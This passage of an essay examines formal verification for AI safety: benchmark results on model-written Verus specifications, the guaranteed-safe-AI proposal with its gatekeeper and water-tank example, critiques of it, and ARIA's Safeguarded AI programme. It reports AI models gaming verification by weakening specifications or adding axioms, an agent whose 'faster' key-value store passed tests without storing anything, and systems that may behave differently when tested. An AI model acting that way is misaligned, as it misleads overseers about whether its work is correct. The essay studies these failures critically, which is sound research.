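| Forbids repeated numbers in the input | rejects the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | a program that fails on repeats can pass |
| Accepts unsorted input | accepts the list 3, 2, 3 | a correct program can fail |
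| Never allows the answer −1 | rejects −1 when 24 is absent | a correct program can fail |
| Allows any position of the number | accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at 1 | a program that returns the wrong position can pass |

Specifications in Verus are logical statements that normally can't run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool that turns them into executable checks. A specification had to pass every test for its problem, and each problem had 234 tests on average. Some tests used inputs or outputs that the specification should accept, and others used ones it should reject. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs.

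Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only cases the specification should accept. So on nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted every case it should have, but also at least one it should have rejected, like the sorting specification that allows an empty list.

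GPT-5.3 Codex could usually solve the problems for which it wrote wrong specifications. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 of these problems, all with a single correct output for each input, and the model wrote a correct Python program for 153. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that had failed a test. Few software projects have hundreds of tests that rivals designed to break them, so most of these mistakes would be harder to find outside a benchmark.

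In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) studied what a model does when verification fails. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, translated ten short Python programs into the language of Why3, another verifier, and wrote their specifications. It had up to ten tries at each program. Programs with simple conditions took 1.5 tries on average, and those with while-loops took 5.5. Bubble sort, an elementary sorting method, still failed after ten. About half of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge, mainly of Why3's libraries, and another 30% were syntax errors. Better documentation might prevent many of these errors.

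More seriously, the model fell back on the simplest specification when it could not prove a complex one. Ten programs are a small sample, but GPT-5 did something similar when it added axioms in Lean. A model judged only on whether the verifier accepts its result can easily succeed by weakening the specification. Someone else can prevent this by setting the specification before the model starts, as Lean's challenge files do for theorems. That person still has to get the specification right, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations into formal language usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

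### The store that stored nothing

A proof can also fail to protect anyone because it makes wrong assumptions about the program's environment. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recomputed them instead.

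Krentsel and colleagues blame two separate gaps. Nobody had written down the requirement that a store keep whatever values its users supply, which seemed too obvious to mention. The benchmark also used predictable values, unlike the arbitrary ones real users save. Fixing either gap would have left the other open. A formal proof closes neither, since it takes the requirements and the assumed environment as given. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed.

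### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring the environment into the proof. Their argument has five main premises:

1. AI systems that could do great harm should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and their developers should have to show that they do.
2. Testing alone cannot show this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently.
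3. A guarantee for untested situations therefore has to rest on a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
4. People can make both good enough, with help from AI, if the world model takes account of its own uncertainty.
5. A verifier can then establish that the system meets the specification, or limit the probability that it does not. It issues a proof that a simple program can check, so nobody has to understand how the AI works.

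For example, an AI system might control the drain of a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, between 0 and 5 litres flow in each minute, and the open drain lets out 8 litres a minute. The safety specification is that the tank never overflows. A gatekeeper, a small program between the AI and the drain, lets the AI keep the drain closed for the next minute only if the tank holds 95 litres or less. Otherwise, the gatekeeper opens the drain.

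The level can rise from 95 litres to at most 100 while the drain is closed, and it falls by at least 3 litres a minute while the drain is open. A tank that starts at or below 100 litres therefore never overflows, whatever the AI tries to do. The proof requires only a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't, so it works without predicting the inflow.

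Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The scale for world models runs from having none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or proved consistent with physics. The scale for specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For something as complex as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program.

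### What happens when the pipe bursts

If a pipe bursts and water flows in at 10 litres a minute, the tank overflows even with the drain open, yet the proof remains valid. Dickson (2024) makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

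Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for errors in the model. Suppose the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step. A system with a proof then stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per minute for the tank, this gives 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. Somebody also has to estimate ε from past inflows, because it doesn't come from the proof, and that kind of evidence is inadequate according to the second premise.

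They also reply that if AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to rule out all of them. A stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, but Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have people study the threats directly.

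Some harms are too complicated to model. Before they helped write the proposal, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson points out that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life.

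In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro answered that the machine would not have to predict anything. A biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This is feasible and well worth doing. It works by leaving the judgment about harm to the board, but researchers could not make any sequence the board had not yet approved.

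Other harms don't allow such a list. A genuine photograph can mislead if somebody posts it out of context, and whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation likewise depends partly on what people do with it. The world model would have to include those people. Dalrymple and colleagues would have it give a range of possible behaviour rather than an exact prediction, and the proof would have to hold for the whole range. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, adds that a model needs to be accurate but not exact, just as "below 50 degrees" can be a true statement about a temperature.

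A range wide enough to be correct may be too wide to be useful. If the inflow to the tank could be anything, no setting of the drain would be safe, and if a reader might react to a sentence in any way, no sentence would be safe either. Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible", and complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings to show that the method works but current and near-future AI to show that it is needed. I think that complaint is largely fair, because in all the convincing examples, such as the list of DNA sequences, any harm must pass through a narrow channel.

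Ammann does not present the method as a solution to every risk from AI, and recommends monitoring the world while the system runs. A sensor on the tank, for example, could report that more than 5 litres a minute were flowing in. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor checks the condition. By the time it detects a burst pipe, though, there may be no safe action left, because the drain can remove only 8 litres a minute.

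Two further objections concern the AI system itself. Dickson asks how someone using a chatbot over the internet could know that the proof describes the system they are using. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) points out that the verifier checks a fixed way of acting against a fixed model, but an agent with a mistaken view of the world may settle into harmful behaviour as it interacts with its environment.

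### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the development of these ideas. David Dalrymple launched the programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Under the 2024 plan, one set of teams would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, another would train specialised AI to use them, and a third would apply both to systems such as power grids. The programme aimed to show that powerful AI can be useful behind a gatekeeper, and so to build agreement that nobody should deploy it without one.

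In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled the training part shortly before applications closed because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved that part's £18 million to the tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

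In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims instead to make society more resilient to AI. By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. It still described its main demonstrations as yet to come, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

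There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components held up against expert attackers on real systems, including a helicopter. Writing the proofs took a great deal of skilled work, and ARIA hopes that with AI they will need much less of it. Cybersecurity also suits the method because much of a program's environment is other software, which is easier to model than a hospital or an economy. ARIA does not give this as a reason for its change of focus, but its programme has moved towards the kind of problem where its critics expected formal methods to work. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more secure software but does not consider it an AI safety agenda. Others replied to Ammann's post that secure software matters for safety too, since it makes powerful models harder to steal.

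### World models and the knowledge bases of the 1980s

For one of ARIA's earlier projects, a team from the start-up HASH set out to model pharmaceutical supply chains and began by interviewing more than 80 people who work in them. Programmers of expert systems started in much the same way, as when they interviewed doctors for MYCIN.

A world model can also fail in the same ways as those systems. A safety specification cannot forbid a harm that the world model has no terms for, just as MYCIN's rules could not mention death. A safety proof treats anything the world model leaves out as impossible, so omitting burst pipes from the model has the same effect as omitting cashews from the kitchen program.

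The task is easier in two respects. A world model has to cover only one setting, whereas Cyc's developers tried to write down common sense in general. A world model can also leave a lot unspecified. The tank model never has to predict how much water will arrive, but MYCIN had to recommend a particular drug.

A current language model could probably draft a year's worth of XCON's rule changes in a day, and it could also read the manuals and interview notes that the rules come from. But somebody still has to check the result. Ammann's thesis acknowledges that as AI takes over proof search, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The specifications in Verus-SpecGym described single competition problems, and the best model still got more than a fifth of them wrong.

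AI models can make the checking easier by producing examples. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ, as Vernie and Grabmair did with translations of EU law. Krentsel and colleagues note that people can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule behind it. For example, a person can see that [] is not the sorted version of [2, 1, 2], even if they never thought to require that the output be a permutation of the input. But the examples won't include a burst pipe if every version of the tank's model leaves burst pipes out.

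Some omissions become visible only when a system is in use. A company may realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds only after an agent has paid one. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend revising the requirements and the model whenever people reject what a deployed system does. Digital could correct XCON this way, because a technician who found a cable missing could report it and someone could fix the rule. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe, so omissions in those systems have to be found before such a failure happens.
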